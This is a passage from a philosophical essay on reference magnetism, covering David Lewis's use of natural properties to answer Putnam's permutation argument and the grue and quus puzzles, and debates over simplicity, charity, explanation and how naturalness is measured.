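# Naturalness, eligibility and reference magnetism as tie-breakers in interpretation

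## The problem of choosing an interpretation, and Lewis's proposal

According to reference magnetism, a view in the philosophy of language, speakers' use of a word only partly determines its meaning. When several candidate meanings fit that use equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. A natural property, in this sense, is one whose bearers objectively resemble one another, as electrons do but the things within a mile of Paris do not. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the view its standard form in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He was replying to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that no amount of use could determine which particular things words refer to.

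The dispute belongs to metasemantics. A semantic claim states what a word means, for instance that "London" refers to London, and metasemantics is the study of what makes such claims true. Most metasemanticists want an explanation that does not already take meaning for granted.

### From sentences to words

An interpretation assigns meanings to all the words of a language. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, describes a two-step account of what makes an interpretation correct, common to Lewis, Donald Davidson and others. The first step collects data about whole sentences. In the simplest version, an interpreter assigns "true" to sentences that the community treats as too obvious to question and "false" to those that it rejects out of hand. A richer version pairs each sentence with truth conditions, the possible situations in which it would be true. Williams (2011), in *Lewis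 on Reference and Eligibility*, gives a French example of how convention can supply this pairing. If speakers have a convention of uttering "la neige est blanche" only when they believe that snow is white, the convention pairs the sentence with the situations in which snow is white.

In the second step, the interpreter looks for meanings of individual words that together yield the right pairings. An interpretation's fit is how well it does this. On the simplest version of the account, fit alone makes an interpretation correct. "London" refers to London because a fitting interpretation assigns London to it, and no deeper fact about the word underlies this.

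The data concern sentences because people use sentences to assert, ask and command. But the truth value of "Billy runs" depends on both what "Billy" picks out and what "runs" applies to, so an interpretation can be wrong about both words and still give the sentence the right truth value.

### The permutation argument

Suppose a world contains three objects: a boy called Billy, the Taj Mahal, and a dog. The boy and the dog run, and the building does not. The language has two names, "Billy" and "the Taj Mahal", one predicate, "runs", and the usual logical words. An interpreter now swaps the referents of the names. That alone would make "Billy runs" false, since it would be about a building. So the interpreter also changes what "runs" applies to, replacing the boy with the Taj Mahal and keeping the dog.

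| | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Billy" refers to | the boy | the Taj Mahal |
| "the Taj Mahal" refers to | the Taj Mahal | the boy |
| "runs" applies to | the boy, the dog | the Taj Mahal, the dog |
| "Billy runs" | true | true |
| "The Taj Mahal runs" | false | false |
| "Something runs" | true | true |
| "Everything runs" | false | false |

"Billy runs" is true in the right-hand column because the Taj Mahal is on the new list, and "The Taj Mahal runs" is false because the boy is not on it. "Something runs" stays true because each list has members, and "Everything runs" stays false because each list leaves out one of the three objects. Sentences that combine these with "not" or "and" also keep their truth values, because their parts do.

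The same method works for any number of objects. Let φ be any permutation of the objects, meaning a one-to-one reshuffling of them. If a name N standardly refers to a, let it now refer to φ(a). If a predicate P standardly applies to the members of a set F, let it now apply to the members of φ(F), the set of their images. Then "N is P" is true on the new interpretation exactly when φ(a) belongs to φ(F). Since φ is one-to-one, this happens exactly when a belongs to F, which is when the sentence is true on the standard interpretation. An induction on the length of sentences extends the result to the other sentences. Three objects have six permutations, including the one that moves nothing, and ten have more than three million.

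Truth conditions do not help, because the interpreter can make the same swap in every possible situation. The interpreter can take "Billy" to refer to the Taj Mahal, and "runs" to apply to the Taj Mahal when the boy runs, to the boy when the Taj Mahal runs, and to anything else when that thing runs. "Billy runs" is then still true in exactly the situations in which the boy runs. Williams notes that an account that relies on fit alone does not rule out interpretations on which "that puffin" refers to a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri. Davidson accepted the result and concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what single words refer to. Lewis thought this absurd, and most of the later discussion starts from his view.

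### Grue and quus

The permuted interpretation gives every sentence the same truth value as the standard one does, including sentences no one ever utters. Two other well-known puzzles involve meanings that agree only on cases people have already met.

Nelson Goodman devised the predicate "grue" for a problem about induction. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though the second implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue. A similar problem arises for meaning. The examined things to which speakers have applied "green" were also grue, so their past use of the word fits either meaning. The date in the definition of "grue" does not resolve the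 problem, because whether a predicate needs a date in its definition depends on which predicates a speaker starts with. Suppose a thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. A speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

The arithmetical case comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, which appeared as a book in 1982 after an earlier version the year before. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes out the function, which Kripke called "quus", as follows:

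x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57. She answers 125, confident that this is what "+" has required all along. In Verheggen's account of the problem, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a sceptic asks what makes her so sure that she did not mean quus, a function that agrees with addition on every sum she has ever done but gives 5 here. She may recall instructions she gave herself, but the sceptic can misread those in the same way. How she is disposed to answer doesn't settle the question either, Lewis observed, since a person who means addition might give up on a large enough problem and complain that it is too hard.

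### Putnam's challenge

Putnam used this looseness to build a general argument against metaphysical realism, by which he meant the view that even a theory ideal by every human standard might be false. He first set out the argument in *Realism and Reason* (1977) and developed it in *Models and Reality* (1980).

An ideal theory is consistent, right in all its observable predictions, and as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. Because it is consistent, a theorem of logic guarantees that it has a model, which is a collection of objects, with sets and relations defined on them, that makes all the theory's sentences true. If we choose a model with as many objects as the world contains, we can pair its objects one-to-one with those of the world and let each predicate apply to the partners of whatever it applied to in the model. On this interpretation the theory is true of the world. Observation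 does not rule out the interpretation either. In the 1980 version of the argument, Putnam replaced the stand-ins for observable things with the things themselves, so that words such as "red" and "hard" apply to them correctly. If nothing could make some other interpretation the intended one, the ideal theory is true on every intended interpretation, and the realist's thought that it might be false makes no sense.

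Lewis remarked that the argument requires little more than reshuffling a model, and that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had anticipated it in 1928. An ideal theory could still be wrong only about how many objects there are.

A natural response is to add a constraint, for example that "cat" might refer to cats because cats, in some suitable way, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory". The statement that words refer to what causes their use becomes part of the ideal theory, and the deviant interpretations make it true as well, by giving "causes" and "refers" deviant meanings. Putnam had already written in 1977 that how "causes" comes to refer to one definite relation is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" refers. He rejected the assumption that a language with a complete use might still lack an interpretation. He proposed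 instead that understanding a sentence consists in knowing how to verify it, and concluded that "we interpret our languages or nothing does".

### Lewis's answer

Lewis accepted that the argument refutes global descriptivism, his name for the theory that the correct interpretation is whichever one makes speakers' total theory true. But he thought Putnam's wider conclusion incredible. He held that words do have fairly determinate meanings, so something besides fit must constrain them, whether or not philosophers can find out what.

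Lewis answered the "just more theory" reply with a distinction that others, including Michael Devitt, had also drawn. An interpretation can make the sentences that describe a constraint true without conforming to the constraint. Suppose the sentence "'Billy' refers to what causes people to say 'Billy'" is added to the example of the boy and the Taj Mahal. The permuted interpretation can make that sentence true by assigning some contrived relation to "causes". But the Taj Mahal still does not cause anyone to say "Billy", so if reference really requires causation, the permuted interpretation is wrong. A sceptic can keep reinterpreting each answer, and by the rules of debate the realist will never win. Lewis granted this but thought it beside the point: "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another."

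Lewis placed his constraint on the referents rather than on their causal links to speakers. He suspected that causal links matter because speakers think of things in causal terms, as whatever they are acquainted with in such-and-such a way. In that case the links are already part of the theory and add no further constraint. The idea of constraining the referents came from G. H. Merrill, who in 1980 had advised realists to answer Putnam this way, though he was not a realist himself. Lewis credited him in both papers. Most sets of things are miscellaneous, but in a few the members share some natural property, and only these sets are eligible to be what a predicate applies to. The things that run are such a set, or near enough. The things that satisfy the three-part definition of the permuted "runs" given above do not resemble one another in this way.

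Lewis's first, all-or-nothing statement of the proposal has two consequences. First, if natural properties are few, there will not be countless eligible interpretations that fit, and there may be none, so an ideal theory can again be false. Second, the constraint holds without anyone stipulating it, so Putnam's slogan about who interprets languages is no objection to it. Lewis also denied that the constraint is a psychological claim that people happen to like natural properties and therefore talk about them. He held that being natural is part of what makes a property the content of a word or a thought in the first place, because without the constraint the problem of interpretation has no solution.

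### Abundant and natural properties

All this presupposes a distinction between abundant and natural properties. Lewis used "property" for any set of things, including merely possible things. Being a donkey is the set of all actual and possible donkeys, and a set assembled at random is equally a property. Properties in this sense are so abundant that any two things share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others, so the fact that two things share one is no evidence that they resemble each other. The natural properties are the small minority that do make the things sharing them resemble each other, and that give things their causal powers. Lewis left open whether to distinguish them by means of universals (the repeatable entities that David Armstrong believed in), by a primitive relation of resemblance, or by taking naturalness itself as primitive. Each option commits its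 holder to objective divisions among classes, which van Fraassen (1997) labelled "anti-nominalism" in *Putnam's Paradox*, a critical reply that reuses Lewis's title.

For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are those that fundamental physics discovers, such as mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks. Hardly any everyday word stands for one of these, so an all-or-nothing division would be useless for interpreting ordinary talk. Lewis therefore made naturalness a matter of degree. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions that leads to it from the perfectly natural ones. These chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, and far longer for miscellaneous sets. Lewis ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, but he counts all of these as elite compared with the vast majority of sets. In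 *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example that negative charge is far more natural than the property of either having negative charge or belonging to a spoon. How to compute the lengths of these definitions, and in what language, is a separate problem.

Particular things differ in the same way, which matters for names. Lewis compared the cat Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of changing matter that is always a few steps behind him. Where Bruce ends, the density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly. The chunk has no such boundary, so it is a poor candidate for what a name refers to.

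Lewis's proposal treats the earlier puzzles alike. Other things being equal, an interpretation that assigns grue to a colour word is worse than one that assigns an ordinary colour. Quaddition, Lewis's word for the quus function, is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, so a person who has done nothing to favour either means addition by default. She can mean quaddition, but only if she says or thinks something that would fit badly with her meaning addition. Such less natural meanings are possible, since the word "grue" does mean grue.

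Lewis held that the interpretation of language should rest on the interpretation of thought, where the same problem arises. In a simplified model, to interpret a person is to assign two functions over possible worlds, one giving probabilities and the other desirabilities. The pair fits if, after any course of evidence, the person behaves as someone with those beliefs and desires rationally would. Exchanging the numbers assigned to two worlds in which the person's evidence and behaviour are exactly alike does not affect fit. With enough such exchanges, an interpreter can represent a sensible person as expecting everything unobserved to be bizarre, or as longing for unobserved horrors, and still get her behaviour right. Lewis excludes such interpretations by presuming that people have reasonable attitudes, including a bias toward believing things green rather than grue.

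### Tie-breaker or weight

Schwarz, in *Reference Magnetism*, distinguishes several views of how much power naturalness has. On the weakest, use first narrows the field, and naturalness then determines which of the remaining candidates is correct. Williams offers a possible case from physics. Before the twentieth century, physicists' use of "mass" fit both rest mass and the sum of mass and kinetic energy, sometimes called relativistic mass, equally well. Hartry Field, who described the case, concluded that the old word was indeterminate between them. Anyone who prefers to say that Newton was talking about rest mass all along needs something to break the tie, and naturalness could do it.

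A stronger answer treats naturalness as a weight, so that an interpretation that makes some accepted sentences false can still be correct if its meanings are natural enough to compensate. Suppose one interpretation makes all of a hundred accepted sentences true using a contrived property, while another makes ninety-seven true using a simple one. If naturalness only breaks ties, the first is correct, but if it is a weight, the second may be, depending on how much naturalness counts against fit. Lewis held this view in 1984. He wrote that fit and eligibility "trade off" and that the correct interpretations strike the best balance between them. He thought it was vague how much each counts and expected some indeterminacy to remain. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that a newly introduced term may therefore express a property that does not quite do what the theory introducing it requires, because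 that property is close to one that does and sufficiently more natural.

On the most extreme view, naturalness would override use altogether. Schwarz imagines that red is so magnetic that every colour word refers to it. It is then hard to see how anyone could use "that book is blue" to convey that the book is blue. This objection is decisive against the extreme view, and it also counts against any version in which naturalness often overrides use.

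Schwarz also argues that cases in which use does not settle meaning support naturalness only as a tie-breaker. This seems right for the meanings of single words. The permuted interpretation ties with the standard one by construction, and grue and quus tie with green and plus on all past use. But Lewis also wanted his reply to Putnam to preserve the possibility that an ideal theory is false. A tie-breaker cannot do this if fit consists in making the total theory true, because some interpretation always fits perfectly and the tie-breaker chooses only among those that do, so the theory always comes out true. The realist can allow for error in an ideal theory only if naturalness can outweigh fit.

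Machine learning has a parallel problem. A system trained on a finite set of examples is in the position of the person who has only done small sums, because many rules agree on all the examples but differ on other cases. The system will in effect adopt one of these rules, and engineers call whatever leads it to that rule its inductive bias. Lewis used the same phrase in 1983 for what an interpreter may rightly attribute to a person, and Putnam had asked in 1980 how the inner symbols of a computing machine could stand for anything outside it when its program deals only with what is inside. But for Lewis the preference for natural meanings is part of what meaning is, so people could not turn out to lack it. The bias of a trained network is a contingent product of its design, data and training procedure, and may or may not favour the rule its makers had in mind.

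## Arguments for letting naturalness constrain meaning

Lewis needed something besides fit to make one interpretation correct, and naturalness would do that. This is a reason to want the constraint to hold, but it doesn't by itself show that it does. Williams remarks that the constraint comes "somewhat from left field" when it is introduced simply to fix indeterminacy. He and others have tried to derive it from more general views about good theories, reasonable beliefs and successful explanations.

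### Simplicity

Williams derives the constraint from Lewis's standards for theories in general:

1. The correct interpretation of a language is the one that the best theory of its sentences assigns.
2. Other things being equal, a simpler theory is better.
3. A theory is simpler if it is shorter when written in a canonical language, whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties.
4. A theory that assigns more natural meanings to words is shorter in that language.
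5. So, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one with the more natural meanings.

Lewis accepted something like the first premise by 1975, well before he adopted natural properties. He called a theory that assigns meanings to words a grammar, and he knew that many grammars yield the same truth conditions for whole sentences. He saw "no way of making objective sense" of the claim that a population uses one of these grammars rather than another. He wrote that the meanings of single words depend on our ways of evaluating grammars and are no more objective than those ways of evaluating.

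The third premise comes from Lewis's account of laws of nature, on which the laws are the generalisations that follow from the theory with the best combination of simplicity and information. But how simple a theory looks depends on the language in which it is stated. Let T be a long physical theory, and let F be a new predicate meaning "is such that T holds". The one-line axiom "something is F" then carries as much information as T, so the demand for simplicity no longer excludes any theory. In 1983 Lewis proposed comparing theories only in the canonical language, where F needs a definition as long as T.

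Williams combines the two ideas. A theory of meaning contains an axiom for each word, such as "'green' applies to x if and only if …", with the canonical definition of green filling the gap. Suppose the fixed part of each axiom has length c, and the definition for the i-th word has length dᵢ. The length of a theory covering n words is then

(c + d₁) + (c + d₂) + … + (c + dₙ) = nc + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

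Rival interpretations of one language cover the same n words, so nc is the same for each and the comparison depends only on the total length of the definitions. Williams measures an interpretation's eligibility by this total, and a shorter total makes it more eligible. On this reading, Lewis in 1983 kept his old condition on meaning, that the best theory is correct, and changed only his account of simplicity. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, likewise treats reference magnetism as a corollary of a widely accepted view of what makes theories good.

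The argument would also explain how linguists can find out what words mean. They prefer simple theories, and that preference is a good guide if simplicity is part of what makes a theory of meaning true. Williams credits Paul Boghossian with noticing that this explanation covers a theorist who studies other people's speech, but not a speaker's ordinary knowledge of what her own words mean.

The first premise is the hardest to accept. Simplicity is usually at most evidence that a theory is true, whereas here it is part of what makes the theory true. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines two grammars of English that disagree only about sentences too long for anyone to understand. One has an extra clause that makes all these sentences mean that God is great. Linguists would reject that grammar, but perhaps only because the clause is a useless complication, not because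 they know it is false. Schwarz also asks why the correct grammar should be the one with the most natural meanings rather than, say, the least natural. The second premise answers this for anyone who already thinks the best grammar is the correct one, but it has no force for someone who, like Schwarz, doubts that the choice among grammars with the same truth conditions has a correct answer.

The third premise also has competitors. Semantics textbooks use English or another natural language, so one might measure simplicity in English. Williams raises several difficulties. If French speakers apply "vert" to a range of shades slightly bluer than green, "vert" should refer to that range, but a preference for meanings with short English names would favour green. Creatures in surroundings for which English has no words could presumably still refer to things around them. And English contains the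 word "refers", so an account of reference that relies on English risks circularity. Williams suspects that a suitably refined English could avoid several of these problems, though the choice of language would still look arbitrary. The objections therefore count against English as it stands, but they do not establish that simplicity should be measured in a language built from physics.

If the argument succeeds, it supports weighing naturalness against fit, since a smooth curve that misses a few data points can be a better theory than a jagged one that passes through them all. The argument does not determine how much weight naturalness should get.

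### Reasonable belief

Another route goes through the interpretation of thought. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, argues that naturalness matters to meaning only because it matters to rationality:

1. A community speaks the language in which its members have a convention of being truthful and trusting, and having such a convention is a matter of having certain beliefs and desires.
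2. People have the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of their behaviour assigns to them, and an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it makes them more reasonable.
3. Someone who has seen many green emeralds, and no others, can reasonably believe that all emeralds are green, but not that all emeralds are grue.
4. So, other things being equal, such a person believes that emeralds are green, and her word "green" means green.

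The second premise is a principle of charity. It favours reasonable beliefs, even if they are false, so an interpreter should expect a person with misleading evidence to be mistaken. Suppose that "green" meant grue. A speaker who said "All emeralds are green" would be truthful only if she believed that unexamined emeralds are blue, and nothing she has seen supports that. Her hearer would be just as foolish to accept it, since he knows that she has never come across those emeralds. An interpreter who takes them to be discussing grue has to call both irrational without good reason.

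Weatherson points out that "natural" now has two uses. Metaphysically natural properties make things objectively resemble one another and figure in laws. Inductively natural properties are those we can reasonably generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones, without first having evidence that they are good properties to generalise with. People readily and reasonably generalise about colours, which contribute little to objective resemblance and have no central role in laws. Being an electron is highly natural in the metaphysical sense, but Weatherson suggests that someone who did not know this would not be justified in inferring the mass of one electron from the mass of another.

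His second reason for the distinction relies on Lewis's view that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that all emeralds are green ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, so sharing it does not make things alike. The same is true of living in a world where all emeralds are grue. The two properties therefore differ little in metaphysical naturalness, yet the evidence supports only one of the beliefs. If charity makes "green" mean green, then the relevant naturalness is the inductive kind.

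An interpreter cannot find out how reasonable a belief is by adding up the naturalness of its parts. Let an emerose be an emerald examined before the date t or a rose not examined before it, and let "gred" mean green if examined before t and otherwise red. "All emeroses are gred" then means that the examined emeralds are green and the unexamined roses are red. Someone who has seen only green emeralds and red roses could reasonably believe this, although both terms are unnatural.

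Weatherson argues that everyone needs inductive naturalness in some form. If no property were better than any other for generalising, a long run of green emeralds would equally support the predictions that the next one will be green, blue, red or purple, because some grue-like predicate fits the run for each prediction. Observation would then never support any prediction. This seems to me the strongest consideration in the debate, since the only way to resist it is to give up induction. But it leaves open why some properties are better for generalising. Weatherson mentions that a property might be fit for induction because it belongs to a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, or because people in fact generalise with it, which is close to Goodman's own view. He admits that a theory of meaning built on such ideas would be a long way from the impression Lewis gives.

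Schwarz doubts that charity needs a general preference for the natural. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. One interpretation that fits her behaviour is that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved, and naturalness would exclude it. Another is that she wants a saucer of mud and thinks that ordering soup is the way to get one. Mud is hardly less natural than soup, so something else must exclude that interpretation, presumably the assumption that people have no basic desire for mud. Schwarz suggests that similar assumptions might exclude the kangaroo interpretation too. This is plausible for soup but less so for grue, which has endlessly many variants. It is hard to see what would unite the separate assumptions needed to exclude them all, except a general preference of the kind Schwarz wants to avoid.

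The argument from charity is also limited because it concerns what people believe. The permuted interpretation, on which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, gives every sentence its usual truth conditions. If the content of a belief is just a set of possible situations, someone who accepts "Billy runs" has the same belief on both interpretations, and charity cannot favour either. On a solution Williams describes, beliefs have parts, so the belief that a certain square is red contains the square and redness. A community could then have a convention of assenting to "that square is red" only when they have a belief with those parts. This would rule out most permutations of words, but the theorist would still have to explain how beliefs come to have one set of parts and not another.

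### Use plus naturalness

Many philosophers sum up Lewis's theory of meaning as "use plus naturalness". Weatherson considers this a good heuristic but a false theory, because it fails whether "use" is understood in a thin or a rich sense. In his example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels walks to the fridge. In the thin sense, the sentence's use is just the observable surroundings in which people utter it. Adding naturalness to that does not exclude some very strange interpretations, such as one on which the sentence describes a mathematical structure. In the rich sense, its use includes what O'Leary believed and what Daniels came to believe. This excludes the mathematical interpretation, which cannot make sense of Daniels walking to the fridge. But naturalness has already helped determine what the two men believe, so it adds nothing further.

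The formula does work in ordinary semantics, where an investigator takes most of the language for granted and asks about one predicate. The predicate's use can then consist in which objects speakers apply it to and what hearers expect of those objects as a result. The puzzles about "green" and "plus" are usually posed this way, which may be why the formula has seemed so attractive.

### Which justification was Lewis's?

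If Weatherson is right, Lewis needed no separate defence of a constraint on words, because he never proposed one as his own view. Schwarz similarly argues in *Lewis on magnetism* that Lewis defended the theory in *Putnam's Paradox*, on which fit and eligibility trade off, only as a good reply on Putnam's terms. In both papers that present the theory, Lewis remarked that it would be better to start from thought. His other work derives the meanings of sentences from conventions, which have no role in this theory. The theory could also give words meanings that none of their users know. In Schwarz's example, someone introduces "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. On the theory, the word would mean only members of the Bush administration, without anyone knowing it, because that class is far more natural.

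Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, defend the opposite reading, partly on the basis of Lewis's letters. In one letter, Lewis wrote that he was fine with one version of a correspondent's suggestion that naturalness constrains reference. On their account, Lewis has two theories, one on which conventions determine the truth conditions of sentences and another on which naturalness determines the referents of words.

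Schwarz replied that the two jobs are not independent. If a community's only mistake is to accept "all birds breathe fire", an interpreter trying to make their total theory true could let "breathe fire" refer to using air sacs to breathe, a fairly natural property that only birds have. Yet by convention the sentence is true only if birds breathe fire. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride had already answered an abstract version of this objection by requiring the referents to fit the conventional truth conditions. That makes the view coherent, as Schwarz allows, but it turns naturalness into a tie-breaker among interpretations that give every sentence the same truth conditions. It also means that conventions, not naturalness, explain how an ideal theory could be false.

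Schwarz is 80 to 90 per cent confident in his reading of Lewis. He concedes that a 1993 footnote counts against it, since Lewis there described some things as by nature more eligible to be referents. In a 1992 paper, Lewis used naturalness to choose the grammatical rules that give meaning to sentences too long for anyone to use. This can support either side. Schwarz observes that it concerns rules and not the referents of words, while Williams thinks it is what we would expect if Lewis wanted the simplest overall theory of meaning. Neither the argument from simplicity nor the one from charity depends on the theory in *Putnam's Paradox*, so both could be sound even if Lewis never held that theory.

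### Explanation

Sider gave a third argument in his 2011 book *Writing the Book of the World*. It begins from the idea that reference does explanatory work:

1. What people's words refer to helps to explain what they say and do.
2. Only a reasonably natural relation can explain anything.
3. The relations that link words to contrived referents are much less natural than the relation that links them to the usual ones.
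4. So reference is not one of those contrived relations.

Suppose a father calls "Billy" and a boy turns round. The fact that the name refers to the boy helps explain why he turns. Someone who claimed it refers to the Taj Mahal could still get from the name to the boy by undoing the permutation, but this extra step would explain nothing further. Unlike the argument from charity, this argument applies directly to single words. It requires the reference relation itself to be natural, and favours natural referents only insofar as they make that relation more natural.

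The weak point of Sider's argument is its first premise. Williams recounts how Hartry Field compared reference to valence, the capacity of a chemical element to form bonds. A list of the elements with their valences would be a laughable account of valence, because valence explains how elements combine and a list does not. Field at first thought that an account of reference also needed more than a list. He later lost confidence that reference explains anything in this way, and came to defend a deflationary view. Williams also describes an intermediate position, on which the truth conditions of sentences explain behaviour and the referents of words matter only because they determine truth conditions. Permuted referents determine the same truth conditions, so on this position they would explain behaviour equally well, whereas Sider's argument needs reference itself to explain something.

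### Naturalness or biology

Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, objects that magnetism is ad hoc and almost "magical" because Lewis takes naturalness as a primitive and has no theory of it. The arguments from simplicity, charity and explanation are a fair reply if the charge is that Lewis invented a condition on meaning to get out of trouble, since each starts from standards that philosophers apply elsewhere. They do not answer the separate complaint that nobody has a test for which properties are natural.

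Kawczyński prefers to ground meaning in evolution, following Ruth Millikan's biosemantics. On Millikan's theory, the proper function of a biological system is whatever its ancestors did that caused systems of that type to survive and multiply. A signal's meaning depends on the functions of the systems that use it. Kawczyński holds that magnetism and biosemantics both eliminate indeterminacy "with ease" and base meaning on facts outside language, but considers biosemantics slightly better because biologists have an empirical theory of evolution, while nobody has one of naturalness.

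That advantage is real, but the verdict on indeterminacy is too generous. A hungry toad snaps at anything small and elongated that moves along its longer axis, including strips of cardboard. Its visual system may have the function of detecting food or of detecting things with that shape and motion, and the toad's history fits both descriptions. Kawczyński grants for the sake of argument that this disqualifies biosemantics as an ordinary theory of meaning, but proposes that it can still guarantee that some interpretation is correct, namely the one most conducive to survival. On this view, evolutionary facts are determinate even where biologists cannot identify them, and small differences in fitness eventually break any tie. But people do the same things, with the same effect on their survival, whether the standard or the permuted interpretation of their words is correct, so selection never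 has a difference to act on. Biology may well separate candidate meanings that have led to different behaviour, but where they have not, a biological theory needs a further constraint, just as a theory based on use does.

### Why natural properties deserve preference

In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, Dasgupta raises a more general difficulty, which he calls the problem of missing value. Sider applies a similar line of thought to reference. We can call the grue-like counterparts of the natural properties "shmatural" and define a relation, "shmeference", that favours them just as reference, according to Lewis, favours natural properties. If Lewis replies that favouring natural properties is part of what reference is, the critic can answer that favouring shmatural properties is equally part of what shmeference is, and ask what is so special about reference.

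The same question arises for each of the arguments above. A theory can be short when written in shmatural terms, and a thinker can generalise with shmatural properties. The realist has to hold that such a theory or thinker is objectively worse, and that this fact does not derive from human habits or interests. Dasgupta surveys possible explanations of this fact and finds none of them satisfactory. He suggests returning to a view like Goodman's, on which the world is a "structureless mess" and people project categories onto it.

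One response is that talk of shmeference changes the subject. Sider thinks realists must say this eventually but cannot begin with it. He compares this response to P. F. Strawson's claim, in defence of induction, that relying on induction is part of what "reasonable" means. People who became more confident that the next raven would not be black each time they saw a black one could say that doing so is part of what *they* mean by "reasonable". Strawson's claim then looks like a report of an arbitrary choice of words.

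On Sider's account, a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under another meaning that serves the same purpose and is just as natural. Some bars serve sour apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini, and purists object. English speakers could have used "martini" either way for the same purpose, and neither use follows the structure of the world more closely, so whether the drink is a martini is not objective. Now suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" had meant lithium-minus, "There is lithium on Mars" would have been false. Yet whether Mars has lithium is plainly objective, which Sider explains by saying that lithium-minus is too unnatural to count.

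Sider then applies the account to the claim that scientists ought to aim for laws, understood as simple generalisations about natural properties. He assumes that a correct account of "ought to aim for" would mention certain natural properties and relations, N. Replacing N with shmatural counterparts yields a different relation, under which scientists "ought" to aim for generalisations about shmatural properties. That relation is much less natural, so it is no more of a threat than lithium-minus. Sider has no worked-out account of this kind of obligation, but he favours one on which the aim is right partly because the actual world contains many true, simple generalisations about natural properties.

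The reply uses naturalness to defend naturalness, and the critic can make the same move by defining "shmobjectivity" in terms of the shmatural. Sider accepts that the two sets of concepts mirror each other. He answers that only one set is natural, and that a realist needs only a reasonable position from which to resist Dasgupta, not an argument that would persuade him or even someone undecided. *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) tries to answer critics on terms less favorable to realism, by arguing that anti-realists face a similar challenge.

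Argument can show that accepting natural properties, and letting them constrain meaning, is a coherent position with some independent support. Weatherson's point about induction also shows that anyone who learns from experience must favour some properties over others that fit the same observations. I doubt that argument alone can take the realist much further. These arguments do not establish that the favoured properties are those with short definitions in terms of physics, and they give someone who starts without Lewis's metaphysics no compelling reason to adopt it. Which properties people and other learners actually favour is an empirical question.

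## How naturalness is measured: length of definition and length of program

Lewis ranked properties by the length of the chain of definitions linking them to the perfectly natural ones, but he did not say how to measure that length. In *New Work* he admitted that defining the simplicity of a formulation was still an "unsolved and difficult problem". Philosophers have since worked out versions of his measure. Computer science has a separate measure, based on the length of programs. The length of a definition depends on the language chosen, and the length of a program depends on the machine chosen.

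### The shortest definition

Williams spells out Lewis's measure in most detail. Besides its predicates for perfectly natural properties, the canonical language contains some general equipment: "and", "not", "everything", identity, variables and brackets, and perhaps a word for the overlap of things that share a part. A definition of a property P is a formula φ(x) of this language that, in every possible situation, is true of exactly the things that have P. Then

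d(P) = the length of the shortest formula that defines P,

and a lower number means a more natural property. As a toy measure of length, Williams counts connectives. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0, and the property of having both scores 1, because its definition needs one "and".

Williams's own proposal is to rank whole interpretations by the total length of their definitions. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis wrote only that an eligible interpretation "maximises the eligibility of referents overall", which leaves open other methods, such as comparing interpretations by their least natural meaning. Suppose one interpretation of a three-word language uses definitions of lengths 5, 5 and 5, and another uses 1, 1 and 9. The second ranks higher by total length (11 against 15), but the first ranks higher by least natural meaning, because its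 longest definition has length 5 rather than 9.

There are also several ways to measure the length of a single definition. Dorr and Hawthorne think it would be in Lewis's spirit to count "or" as adding more length than "and". They say the same of counting the states of the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that prints the definition. By that measure, a long definition with a regular pattern would still be simple.

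They also describe a dilemma about names. Without names, the canonical language may have no definition of the property of living in Oxford. But if it has a name for every property and the word "instantiates", then every property has a definition of the form "x instantiates p" and so counts as very natural.

### Why the language has to be privileged

A change of vocabulary can make almost any definition short. Lewis's predicate F, "is such that theory T holds", shortened a physical theory to one line. If such predicates were allowed, the best theory would imply every truth, and every regularity, however accidental, would count as a law. Similarly, if we add a predicate for whatever the permuted interpretation assigns to "runs", that contrived meaning has a one-word definition.

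Grue and bleen show that the problem doesn't depend on strange new predicates. Let E mean "is examined before t". The definition of grue in terms of "green" and "blue" is "(E and green) or (not E and blue)", which has four connectives. The definition of green in terms of "grue" and "bleen" has the same form.

| Connectives needed to define | Starting from "green" and "blue" | Starting from "grue" and "bleen" |
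|---|---|---|
| green | 0 | 4 |
| blue | 0 | 4 |
| grue | 4 | 0 |
| bleen | 4 | 0 |

The two columns are mirror images, so length alone gives no reason to prefer green. Measuring length in the canonical language removes the symmetry. If defining green in that language takes n connectives and defining blue takes m, the obvious definition of grue takes n + m + 4, plus whatever connectives E requires.

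Dorr and Hawthorne show that we can't identify the right vocabulary without appealing to naturalness just by looking for a minimal stock of predicates that is enough to describe everything. If a set of properties settles all the facts, and its members can combine in every logically consistent way, the same is true of the set of their negations.

### Physics

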